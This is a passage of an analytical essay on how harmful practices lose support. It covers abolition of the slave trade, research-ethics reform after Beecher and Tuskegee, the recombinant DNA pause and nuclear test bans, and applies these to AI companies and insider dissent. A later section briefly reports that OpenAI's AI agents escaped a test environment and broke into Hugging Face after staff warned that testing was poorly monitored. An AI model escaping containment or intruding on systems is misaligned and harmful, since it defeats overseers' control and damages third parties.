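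British writers then called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side meant to free anyone, but their argument made slavery something people could be blamed for, rather than a fact of life. If supporting slavery was shameful, opposing it could bring credit to a person or a country. After Britain lost the war, its governing class spent a few years asking what had gone wrong with the empire, and people with doubts about the slave trade found it easier to raise them.

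Different groups could then use the cause for their own purposes. Quakers had first given up slaveholding to reinforce their Quaker identity. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wanted a wider reform of morals, according to CEME's *William Wilberforce* (2024). The organiser Thomas Clarkson, still in his twenties, hoped to make his name. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that such motives don't make people insincere, and that Benezet may be the only abolitionist for whom no other aim mattered as much as abolition.

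An older explanation for abolition is that the slave trade was becoming unprofitable. New Humanist argues that Appiah dismisses this too readily. Brown replies that the campaign began when the trade was at its height, and that he knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that decided on their own to stop. This is a strong answer to the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't rule out economic motives among the politicians who voted for abolition, which Brown accepts some of them had.

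He is less consistent about how easily history could have gone differently. He told 80,000 Hours that abolition was very unlikely given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that the end of slavery worldwide was not inevitable, and declines to call it unlikely. The 80,000 Hours notes to the interview give an argument for the stronger view. If abolition had been bound to happen, several independent movements should have arisen over the centuries, but only one lasted.

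A single case can't settle this. After 1815 Britain used its diplomatic and military power to make other countries give up the slave trade, so a second movement had little chance to develop independently. Brown himself says nobody can prove what would have happened without the first movement.

### Evidence and the vote of 1807

Evidence from inside the slave trade was in print 25 years before a national movement against it began. In 1762 Benezet published an anonymous account by a repentant Liverpool slave trader. The article *'I was an Eye-witness'* argues that the writer was probably John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*.

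Most British people never saw a slave ship or a plantation. Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares abolition with campaigns against factory farming, suggests that this distance helped people to tolerate slavery. The London committee, formed in 1787 to campaign against the slave trade, set out to show the public how brutal it was. Clarkson travelled more than 35,000 miles around Britain, according to It Wisnae Us's *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*, while the committee collected and distributed evidence.

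Newton now wrote under his own name and testified to official inquiries, as the Cowper and Newton Museum's *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet* describes. Olaudah Equiano, an African campaigner who had worked on other people's legal cases for freedom in Britain, published his autobiography in 1789.

The best-known evidence was a 1788 diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed 454 people lying in the hold, each with 16 inches of width. The committee sent a copy to every member of both Houses, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, and distributed it around the country. Clarkson, who had drawn up the plan himself and so was not a neutral judge, wrote that it struck everyone who saw it with instant horror. Readers could grasp the diagram in seconds, without having to trust a witness's description of suffering.

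The committee also organised petitions, which gathered more than 100,000 signatures in 1788, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland, where one campaigner had toured for three months. The National Library of Scotland holds a pamphlet from that year with sample petitions for people to copy. Petitions let Scots take part even though most of them could not vote. Planters, merchants and shipowners petitioned in defence of the trade.

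In July 1788 Parliament passed Dolben's Act, which limited the number of slaves a ship could carry according to its tonnage. In 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. A year later, after a second wave of petitions, the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the trade continued for another fifteen years.

Events abroad had made abolishing the slave trade look dangerous. France was in revolution, and in 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began the uprising that overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* suggests that the campaign's association with radical politics may have harmed it.

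The deadlock ended for reasons that had little to do with slavery. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, and the new government happened to include Lord Grenville, Charles James Fox and others who had long supported abolition. Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was one of the few things the government's members could get done together. The Commons voted for it on 24 February 1807.

Historians disagree about how much the petitions contributed. Discovering Bristol credits supporters inside Parliament rather than mass support. Seymour Drescher emphasises new ways of mobilising the public, and d'Anjou and Van Male, in *The Abominable Traffic*, note that the debate of the late 1780s surprised the abolitionists as well as their opponents. The two views are compatible if the evidence and the petitions had their effect early. The diagram, the testimony and most of the petitions were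 already public when the campaign stalled, so they can't by themselves explain why it succeeded in 1807. But by 1792 they had made abolition a lasting issue in Parliament, and ambitious politicians had to take a position on it.

The law of 1807 ended the British slave trade but left slavery in place. Many campaigners had expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped, but it didn't. During the 1820s the slaveholders' allies in Parliament helped write the rules meant to make slavery milder. When Parliament voted to free the slaves in 1833, it compensated the owners.

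### Resistance by those harmed

Brown acknowledges that Clarkson and his colleagues never really asked enslaved people what they wanted. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the enslaved a much larger part in the change. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people with power over others tend to set moral rules in their own favour and then sincerely believe the rules are fair.

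Argument alone does little to correct this bias, because the bias also affects how people apply principles. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) found that appeals to the Golden Rule were largely ineffective in the American debate over slavery. Slaveholders could say they did treat slaves well, and many claimed slaves were happier than Northern factory workers.

Opponents of slavery could be biased too. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that the rights of both women and slaves were being violated. He thought women should have equal rights at once, but proposed to free many slaves only after decades, partly to protect their owners' fortunes.

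Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which people who reject a rule complain about it, demand that it change, and interfere with its operation. Enslaved people broke tools, left plantations without permission and ran away. Abolitionists petitioned and boycotted sugar. Contention puts pressure on the powerful and produces evidence. Slaves escaped to the North in a steady stream, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved, which refuted the claim that slaves were happy.

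Newton's life seems to support her. He was already religious when he traded in slaves, and the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of her lectures, dates his horror at his past to the years after a movement had begun to challenge the trade. But if he did write the confession of 1762, his conscience troubled him much earlier. The movement would then have given him a reason to speak openly about a wrong he had already recognised, which is closer to Brown's account.

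Critics also say that Anderson draws strong conclusions from a single example, and that her view implies poor prospects for those who can't protest, such as animals or future generations. Yet laws do protect animals and young children. Anderson can reply that other people may protest on their behalf, as the sugar boycotters did for enslaved people, but that reply weakens the claim that the people harmed must lead the correction.

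Resistance also doesn't always help a campaign in the short run. The Haitian revolution freed the people who fought in it, but it may have delayed abolition in Britain. Most slaveholders did not change their minds. Parliament outvoted and compensated the British ones, and the American ones lost a war. Contention seems to influence mainly bystanders. In Anderson's own example from the American civil rights movement, which also involves the shame Appiah describes, televised violence embarrassed people in the North, and businesses there pressed the southern branches of department stores to desegregate.

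Protest can also serve bad causes, so a successful movement isn't proof of moral progress. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change by the process that produced it. A new norm deserves more trust if people reached it by reducing bias or by trying a different way of living. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats post-slavery societies in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind. Freed people there disputed the terms of their work and so helped to define what freedom meant.

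### What the accounts imply for a small industry

Some critics of AI companies compare safety-minded people who take jobs there to people in the 1850s who disapproved of slavery but made their living from it. Others, including some who readily compare slavery with factory farming, reject the comparison because the worst harms people fear from AI are uncertain, whereas the suffering of enslaved people was real. The four accounts don't depend on any such comparison. They concern how a custom loses support, not how wrong it was, and they cover practices as different as a duel between two willing gentlemen and the sale of millions of captives.

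Appiah's and Mackie's accounts conflict most over whether one company could change alone when only a handful of companies are involved. On Appiah's account, it could if its staff and leaders came to find a practice shameful. On Mackie's, it would lose too much by changing alone, so it would wait for a joint pledge. The footbinding pledge bound the families of future husbands as well as those of daughters, whereas a promise among AI developers to publish safety evaluations covers only the sellers. A comparable pledge would also require large customers to promise not to buy a model without a published evaluation.

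Brown's account suggests that a company that attacks a rival's safety record for advantage might help make the practices it criticises blameworthy, even if it has no intention of changing its own. Anderson's account suggests that executives who defend a profitable practice may be sincere, so debating them would achieve little.

None of the four developed these accounts to explain AI companies. The last column of the table is therefore inference.

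| Account | What triggers change | Who must be persuaded | What evidence does | Prediction for a small industry with few firms and high stakes (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah | A practice that brought respect begins to bring shame | The people whose respect the practitioners want | Turns private disapproval into embarrassment | A firm drops a practice when researchers and customers it wants to impress find it disgraceful. If it cares only about reputation, it may hide the practice instead |
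| Mackie | Enough people leave the practice together | People whose choices depend on one another | Lowers the number who must move together and shows that an alternative exists | No firm moves alone. Change is fast once rivals and major customers make a joint pledge and can check that others keep it |
| Brown | A political conflict makes it useful to blame someone for the practice | Politicians, who may have other reasons to act | Keeps the question open until a political opportunity comes | Doubts lead to little action for years. A dispute between firms or governments, or a change of leadership, then brings change at a time nobody can predict |
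| Anderson | People harmed by the practice, and their allies, disrupt it | Lawmakers and bystanders, because the practitioners' interests bias them | Shows that the people affected do not accept the practice | Internal debate favours the firm's interests. Change comes when affected people learn of the practice and can interrupt business |

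## Research practices that changed after exposure

Researchers have also had to give up practices, including some they considered ordinary science. These cases are closer to AI development than duelling is, because the people whose conduct was questioned were also the experts on its risks. In medicine, genetics and nuclear testing, outsiders had to decide how much to trust what those experts told them.

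### Experiments on patients

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 22 human experiments he considered ethically wrong or doubtful. In some of them, according to *Harvard Magazine*, doctors had withheld treatment from patients with typhoid, infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, and injected people with live cancer cells without their knowledge.

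Beecher found his examples in published research. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, he went through 100 consecutive articles from 1964 in one "excellent journal" and picked out 12 that raised serious ethical concerns.

He had tried to raise the matter before. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* (Harkness, Lederer and Wikler) explains that a long scholarly article he published in 1959 drew little attention. In March 1965, at a conference sponsored by a drug company, he gave a group of journalists 18 examples of such breaches and told them that the problem was "almost, one fears, universal". Several leading newspapers covered the talk. Some colleagues accused him of breaking professional etiquette by going public, and of presenting exceptions as the rule. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a longer version of the talk.

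Beecher left the researchers' names and the references to their articles out of the published paper to protect the researchers from prosecution. The following year, a British doctor, Maurice Pappworth, named researchers and their institutions in a book. Harkness and colleagues judge that Beecher's milder approach had more immediate influence, and note that his profession saw him as one of its elite.

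ACHRE, an American government committee on radiation experiments, traced the main new rule to an order by the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, on 8 February 1966, four months before Beecher's paper came out. These dates don't fit very well with *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991), where David Rothman opens his history with Beecher and writes that change "began with a whistle-blower and a scandal".

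Under the order, the Public Health Service would fund outside research on people only if the researcher's colleagues first reviewed it. The reviewers had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the risks and possible benefits. The service described the resolution behind the order as the culmination of several years of study. Officials were worried about a lawsuit over the cancer-cell injections, which the service had helped to fund, and a senator was asking why the consent rules for drug trials didn't apply to other research.

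Beecher's talk may have added to the pressure, since the press reported it months before the resolution. The paper itself can't have caused the order, but it probably helped persuade doctors that they needed one. Many experts still resisted. When critics attacked the hepatitis experiments again in 1971, the editors of both leading American medical journals defended them. The doctor who led the cancer-cell study went through a disciplinary hearing and later became president of the American Association for Cancer Research.

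### What the Tuskegee story added

Since 1932 the Public Health Service had been following nearly 400 black men with syphilis, and about 200 without it, in Macon County, Alabama. Its doctors told the infected men only that they had "bad blood", and gave them no effective treatment even after penicillin could easily cure the disease. The men agreed to autopsies in return for free meals and burial expenses. They and their families could see the illness, but didn't know that doctors were deliberately leaving it untreated.

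Peter Buxtun traced people with venereal disease for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* describes how he heard a colleague mention the Tuskegee syphilis study in the coffee room. He telephoned the federal disease-control centre and asked for everything it had on the study, and staff posted him about ten reports. He compared them with the records of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors, then wrote to the head of the service's venereal disease section in November 1966.

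Officials summoned Buxtun to Atlanta in March 1967 and told him off. He wrote again in 1968, warning that a study made up entirely of black men was "political dynamite". The section head then convened a panel that included outside experts, and in 1969 the panel let the study continue. Buxtun left for law school but kept raising the subject with reporters, one of whom showed no interest. In 1972 he gave the documents to Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. Heller's story appeared on 25 July, and Alabama Public Radio (2024) reports that it led to congressional hearings and a class-action lawsuit.

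The study had never been secret. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the findings had appeared in medical journals. At least two doctors at other universities and one other employee of the service had objected, but Buxtun didn't know about them. Like the engineers who complained privately in the earlier example, the objectors had no way of knowing how many others had objected.

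Heller's story therefore mattered more for who read it than for the facts it disclosed. Unlike most doctors who came across the study in a journal, newspaper readers did not take its methods for granted. Publishing a system card may likewise achieve little if its only readers already accept the practices it describes.

Formal federal guidelines existed before the Tuskegee study was exposed, contrary to what The American Scholar states, but they had largely missed the study. *Report on Charge III*, written by Katz, Brown and colleagues for a government panel on research rules in 1973, explains that the 1966 order covered only outside researchers, whereas the Public Health Service ran Tuskegee itself. The service extended review to its own research in 1967, but didn't require committees to keep checking a project after approving it. Researchers were supposed to report any problems themselves.

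The table separates the changes by date. The last column is partly inference, because no document shows what would have happened without Beecher or Buxtun.

| Period | What changed | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Before Beecher's paper, to June 1966 | Colleagues must review research that the Public Health Service funds elsewhere | A lawsuit, a senator's questions and officials' own studies, perhaps helped by Beecher's 1965 talk |
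| Between the paper and the press story, to July 1972 | Review spreads to behavioural research, to the service's own projects and to all research its parent department funds | Officials extending the first rule, with more support from doctors after Beecher's paper |
| After the press story | The Tuskegee study ends. In 1974 the department's policy becomes a regulation and Congress passes the National Research Act | Public exposure of Tuskegee, along with other research scandals |

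The Act set up a commission to identify the principles behind research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, set out three. *Personalized Trial Ethics and Institutional Review Board Submissions* summarises them as respect for persons (letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to), beneficence (maximising benefits and reducing the risk of harm) and justice (sharing the benefits and burdens of research fairly).

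Public exposure ended the study and led to a law within two years, whereas Buxtun's complaints to officials between 1966 and 1968 had changed nothing. But the committees that enforced the law had already existed for years. Katz and colleagues counted more than 700 institutions with such a committee, and most of the committees in one survey reviewed all clinical research, regardless of who funded it.

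The main penalty was the loss of research funds, which the National Academies note the government could withhold. Katz and colleagues found that officials had no effective procedures for dealing with breaches, and that researchers far too often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". The panel wanted a permanent national board, independent of the department, because a department that both conducted and funded research could hardly judge it impartially. Congress created only a temporary advisory commission and left the department in charge.

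### Revolution or reform

The philosopher Robert Baker sees the rise of modern bioethics as a moral revolution. His book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* applies Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions to morality (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020). Kuhn thought scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm. Results that don't fit, called anomalies, can accumulate until they cause a crisis and scientists adopt a different paradigm.

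In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues describe Baker's account of how these revolutions happen. Some people encounter a moral anomaly, something the accepted morality handles badly, and become dissidents who deliberately try to change what their community thinks is right. If they succeed, people adopt new moral concepts and standards, with rules or laws to match, and come to see the old practice as unthinkable. Baker distinguishes revolution from reform, which leaves the moral paradigm unchanged, and from drift, in which morality changes without anyone campaigning for it.

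When Buxtun read the Nuremberg records in the library one evening, two decades had passed since the judges called voluntary consent "absolutely essential." A Michigan court had said in 1935 that experiments needed the patient's knowledge and consent. Katz and colleagues observed that researchers generally disapproved of neglecting consent in theory but often accepted such neglect in practice. The reforms of the 1970s can therefore be seen as requiring doctors to follow a rule they already professed.

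The stronger case for calling this a revolution is that researchers lost the authority to judge their own experiments. But Beecher, the best-known dissident, hadn't wanted that. He doubted that anyone could obtain fully informed consent, and he trusted a conscientious researcher more than a committee. He helped bring about a system he didn't believe in, which fits poorly with a theory that defines revolutions partly by what the dissidents intended.

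Other philosophers have criticised the comparison with science more generally. In 1978 Palmer and Schagrin objected to an earlier version of it, arguing that morality has no real equivalent of a paradigm that fails because of anomalies. Klenk and colleagues note that Baker mentions this objection but doesn't answer it. Nigel Pleasants answers it by suggesting that a moral paradigm is the everyday practice ordinary people share, not a set of assumptions among professional ethicists.

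Philip Kitcher doubts that individual moral insight causes revolutions, but he accepts that brave individuals can start a public debate that later causes one. Buxtun's experience fits this view well. Cecilie Eriksen argues that the causes vary too much for any single model, and that some revolutions are unintended. Her view is harder to test than Baker's because it predicts less, but it allows for the lawsuits and committee meetings that produced the 1966 rule.

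### The pause on recombinant DNA

Geneticists stopped to consider the risks of their work before anyone had shown that it did harm. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. When other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, Berg postponed the experiment.

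In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. No law backed the request, but researchers seem to have followed it. The field was small and some of its most prominent members had signed, so anyone who went ahead and published the results would probably have lost the respect of their peers.

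About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work, with precautions that depended on how risky each experiment seemed. These included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their grants, but the guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money.

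The guidelines came about two years after the letter, without a scandal or an injured patient. Scientists held nearly all the evidence, and at this stage much of it was guesswork. The public could see only the possibility of harm.

The public became involved anyway in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Several Harvard scientists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council paused that kind of work. It then appointed a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, to investigate. After months of listening to both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The city made the recommendations law in February 1977, and the law also covered laboratories without federal money.

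The residents' decision is evidence against the fear that laypeople will ban whatever they don't understand, though the public might behave differently elsewhere. The decision also addressed a gap in the scientists' guidelines.

Critics think scientists kept control by defining the question. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons and human genetic alteration off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this turned a social question into a technical one, which scientists were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that the meeting was short and safety was the urgent problem.

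The criticism is convincing about what the meeting left out, but less so as a claim that the scientists only wanted to protect their freedom, since they could have kept quiet about a danger few outsiders had noticed. Some probably wanted both to prevent accidents and to avoid legislation. Scientists lobbied against the recombinant DNA bills that came before Congress in 1977, and none became law. AI companies' safety frameworks raise a similar question, because each company decides which dangers its framework covers.

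The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions. Researchers had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 NIH scientists reported a test meant to approximate the worst case. They exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself.

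Wright attributes the relaxation partly to growing commercial and international competition. It is hard to say how much that competition mattered, since many of the scientists who assessed the evidence also wanted looser rules. But the mouse experiment could have revealed a hazard, so it was better evidence than a few years without accidents. It supported relaxing the rules for routine work, not for experiments designed to make a dangerous microbe more harmful.

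### Nuclear tests in the air and underground

Fallout from nuclear tests reached people who had nothing to do with the tests. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Fallout also settled on grass that cows ate. It contained strontium-90, which behaves much like calcium in the body, so it passed into milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 so that scientists could measure the strontium-90 in them.

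Governments kept the details of their nuclear bombs secret, but any competent laboratory could measure the fallout, so nobody needed an insider to prove that it existed. People argued about how much harm it did. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if the tests continued. Edward Teller, who promoted the development of nuclear weapons, replied that smoking shortened lives far more.

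In August 1963, nine years after the fishing boat incident, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris left their territory. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes the treaty's stated aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

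The visibility of nuclear tests influenced the choice of method even before governments stopped the tests the public could see. In 1956, the head of testing at one American laboratory had to wait up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. He later recalled that such worries had encouraged the development of underground testing. The United States carried out its first fully contained underground nuclear explosion in 1957.

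Underground tests were harder for the other side to detect. Tests in the air gave off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris that instruments could pick up. A deep underground test produced only seismic waves, which looked much like those from an earthquake. In 1958 experts knew one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downwards at some of them. This method required many reliable stations.

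American experts wanted about 650 monitoring posts, and Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110. A British compromise of 160 to 170 posts would have identified 90% of events equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. It would also have left between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year to inspect, depending on whether the Soviet or the American estimate was right. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying.

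According to the IAEA, the United States and Britain offered two alternative test bans in August 1962. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other allowed underground tests and required no inspections. A year later, the two governments and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty similar to the second. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that "the inspection issue went away" once they excluded underground tests.

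This is good evidence that verification limited the treaty, although an offer to ban everything carries little risk if the other side seems certain to refuse. Public concern about fallout doesn't explain the timing well either. The United States and Britain had already proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests alone in April 1959, but it took four more years and the Cuban Missile Crisis to get an agreement. The treaty also covered deep space, where a test would have added almost no fallout to milk.

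Military interest is more apparent in what happened afterwards. Six countries carried out over 1,500 underground tests in the next three decades, about one a week. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If verification had been the only obstacle, a full ban should have followed fairly soon, but negotiators didn't agree on a text until 1996.

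Military interest may also have influenced the evidence about verification. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected the first contained underground test. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, based on an ambiguous recording from Alaska.

Atmospheric tests were visible to both the public and rival governments, so the effects of visibility and verification are hard to separate in 1963. By about 1970, governments could detect most underground tests of military importance, but the public still saw no harm from them, and testing continued. Public alarm therefore seems to have led governments to negotiate, while the inspection dispute best explains why they went no further in 1963. The demand for new weapons and the lack of public pressure better explain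 why testing continued in the decades after that.

The treaty reduced fallout. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought it did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also moved testing to where fewer people would object. A rule that applied only to publicly released AI models might similarly give companies a reason to keep their riskiest uses in-house.

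No inspectors enforced the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Each government monitored the others with its own instruments and decided what to make public. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes underground tests that leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders even after 1963. American officials identified "technical violations" by the Soviet Union, but an informal understanding between the two governments kept such complaints out of public view.

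## What insiders contribute, and what it costs them

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 members of Congress, who cite The New York Times.

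Outsiders couldn't have given that warning, because they couldn't see the tests. But the employees gave it only to people who were free to ignore it.

When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers take complaints more seriously if they think the complainers might leave. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the organisation's standards are often the first to go.

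Insiders who object give outsiders facts they couldn't get elsewhere. They also show colleagues who share their concerns that they aren't alone, which in the threshold model can matter more than the facts. Managers have a reason to listen to insiders who are hard to replace, because those insiders might leave.

That last kind of pressure can work against oversight as well as for it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman, reportedly because it believed he had misled its members. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Many threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Four employees known for their concern about safety seem not to have signed, and all four had left by the following May.

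### Leaving quietly and leaving loudly

One of the four was Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping the promise. OpenAI had already disbanded the team when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that they said they would accept later releases if safety required them.

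Daniel Kokotajlo had more money at stake when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company's standard exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising it for life. He refused to sign, though this put shares he had already earned at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts their value at nearly $2 million.

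OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (24 May 2024) quotes the company's statement that it would remove the clause from its exit papers. OpenAI also released former employees from the promise, except where it bound both sides. The company apologised for not acting sooner and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

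OpenAI had little reason to defend the clause once outsiders knew about it, because dropping it delayed no product and gave rivals no advantage. The clause had probably lasted that long because the people best placed to complain about it had signed it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements so broad that staff couldn't raise their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct, were little help because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

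### From 13 signatures to over a thousand

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They asked for development of the most advanced AI to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who had coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatories including herself. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

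The rise from 13 signatures in 2024 to more than 1,300 in 2026 is not necessarily a norm cascade, though the public count may well have encouraged some people to sign. The signatories of the 2024 letter were criticising their own employers' contracts, whereas those of the 2026 letter wanted governments to slow every company down, which an employee can support without being disloyal to her own. The 2026 signatories had also just seen a serious attack. Some of the increase may reflect how many more people AI companies now employ.

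Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading companies, which would mean those companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Some of those who didn't sign presumably disagreed with the letter, and others may have agreed but kept quiet. Nobody can tell how many are in each group without a survey like the one Bursztyn and colleagues ran in Riyadh.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of pacing only in September, after a resignation had attracted far more attention than the letter.

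### A resignation and the colleagues who backed it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also described a form of preference falsification, saying that executives and senior researchers admitted their fear in private but toned it down for the press.

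Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to, but hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He also didn't reveal a document or an incident. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, but better evidence of what his colleagues believed, because they could confirm or deny it.

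Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, confirmed part of Coxon's account almost at once, writing that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best, which Coxon would presumably dispute. Other Anthropic employees backed Coxon.

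Two days after the resignation, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted a similar estimate under his own name. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes both posts. This fits the threshold model well, since each public statement made the next look less eccentric. But some of these people had been worried for years, so the resignation probably changed their public statements more than their views.

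Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He therefore had no stake in the company's value, which made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating its models' power for profit. Giving up the shares also made his alarm more believable.

The resignation also depended on outsiders. With help from an OpenAI employee, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack and published a report on how the agents behaved. Coxon, who worked for a rival of OpenAI, called the report a shock, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He resigned days later, and his posts drew more than 125 million views.

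### What scarce researchers can obtain

Few people can do the most advanced AI research, and companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) argues that this scarcity gives top researchers great influence over their employers. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

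Curi gives several examples. After some researchers publicly criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, Brockman dropped his plan to give it a further $25 million. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees claim to have helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with legislators.

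OpenAI explains the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that there is a lot of debate inside the company, but that its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology and how fast it is advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and to the safety incidents. The executives had come to expect some regulation, so they preferred to influence the rules.

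These pressures all grew in the same months and pushed the same way, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the change. The cancelled donation is the strongest evidence that the researchers had influence, because they had criticised that particular group. Support for the two bills is weaker evidence, since a company that expects to be regulated has its own reasons to back a bill it can accept.

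The influence also belongs to a small group. A junior engineer or policy analyst may be just as likely as a leading scientist to notice a skipped test, but is much easier to replace. If AI systems take over more of the research, even leading scientists may become easier to replace.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

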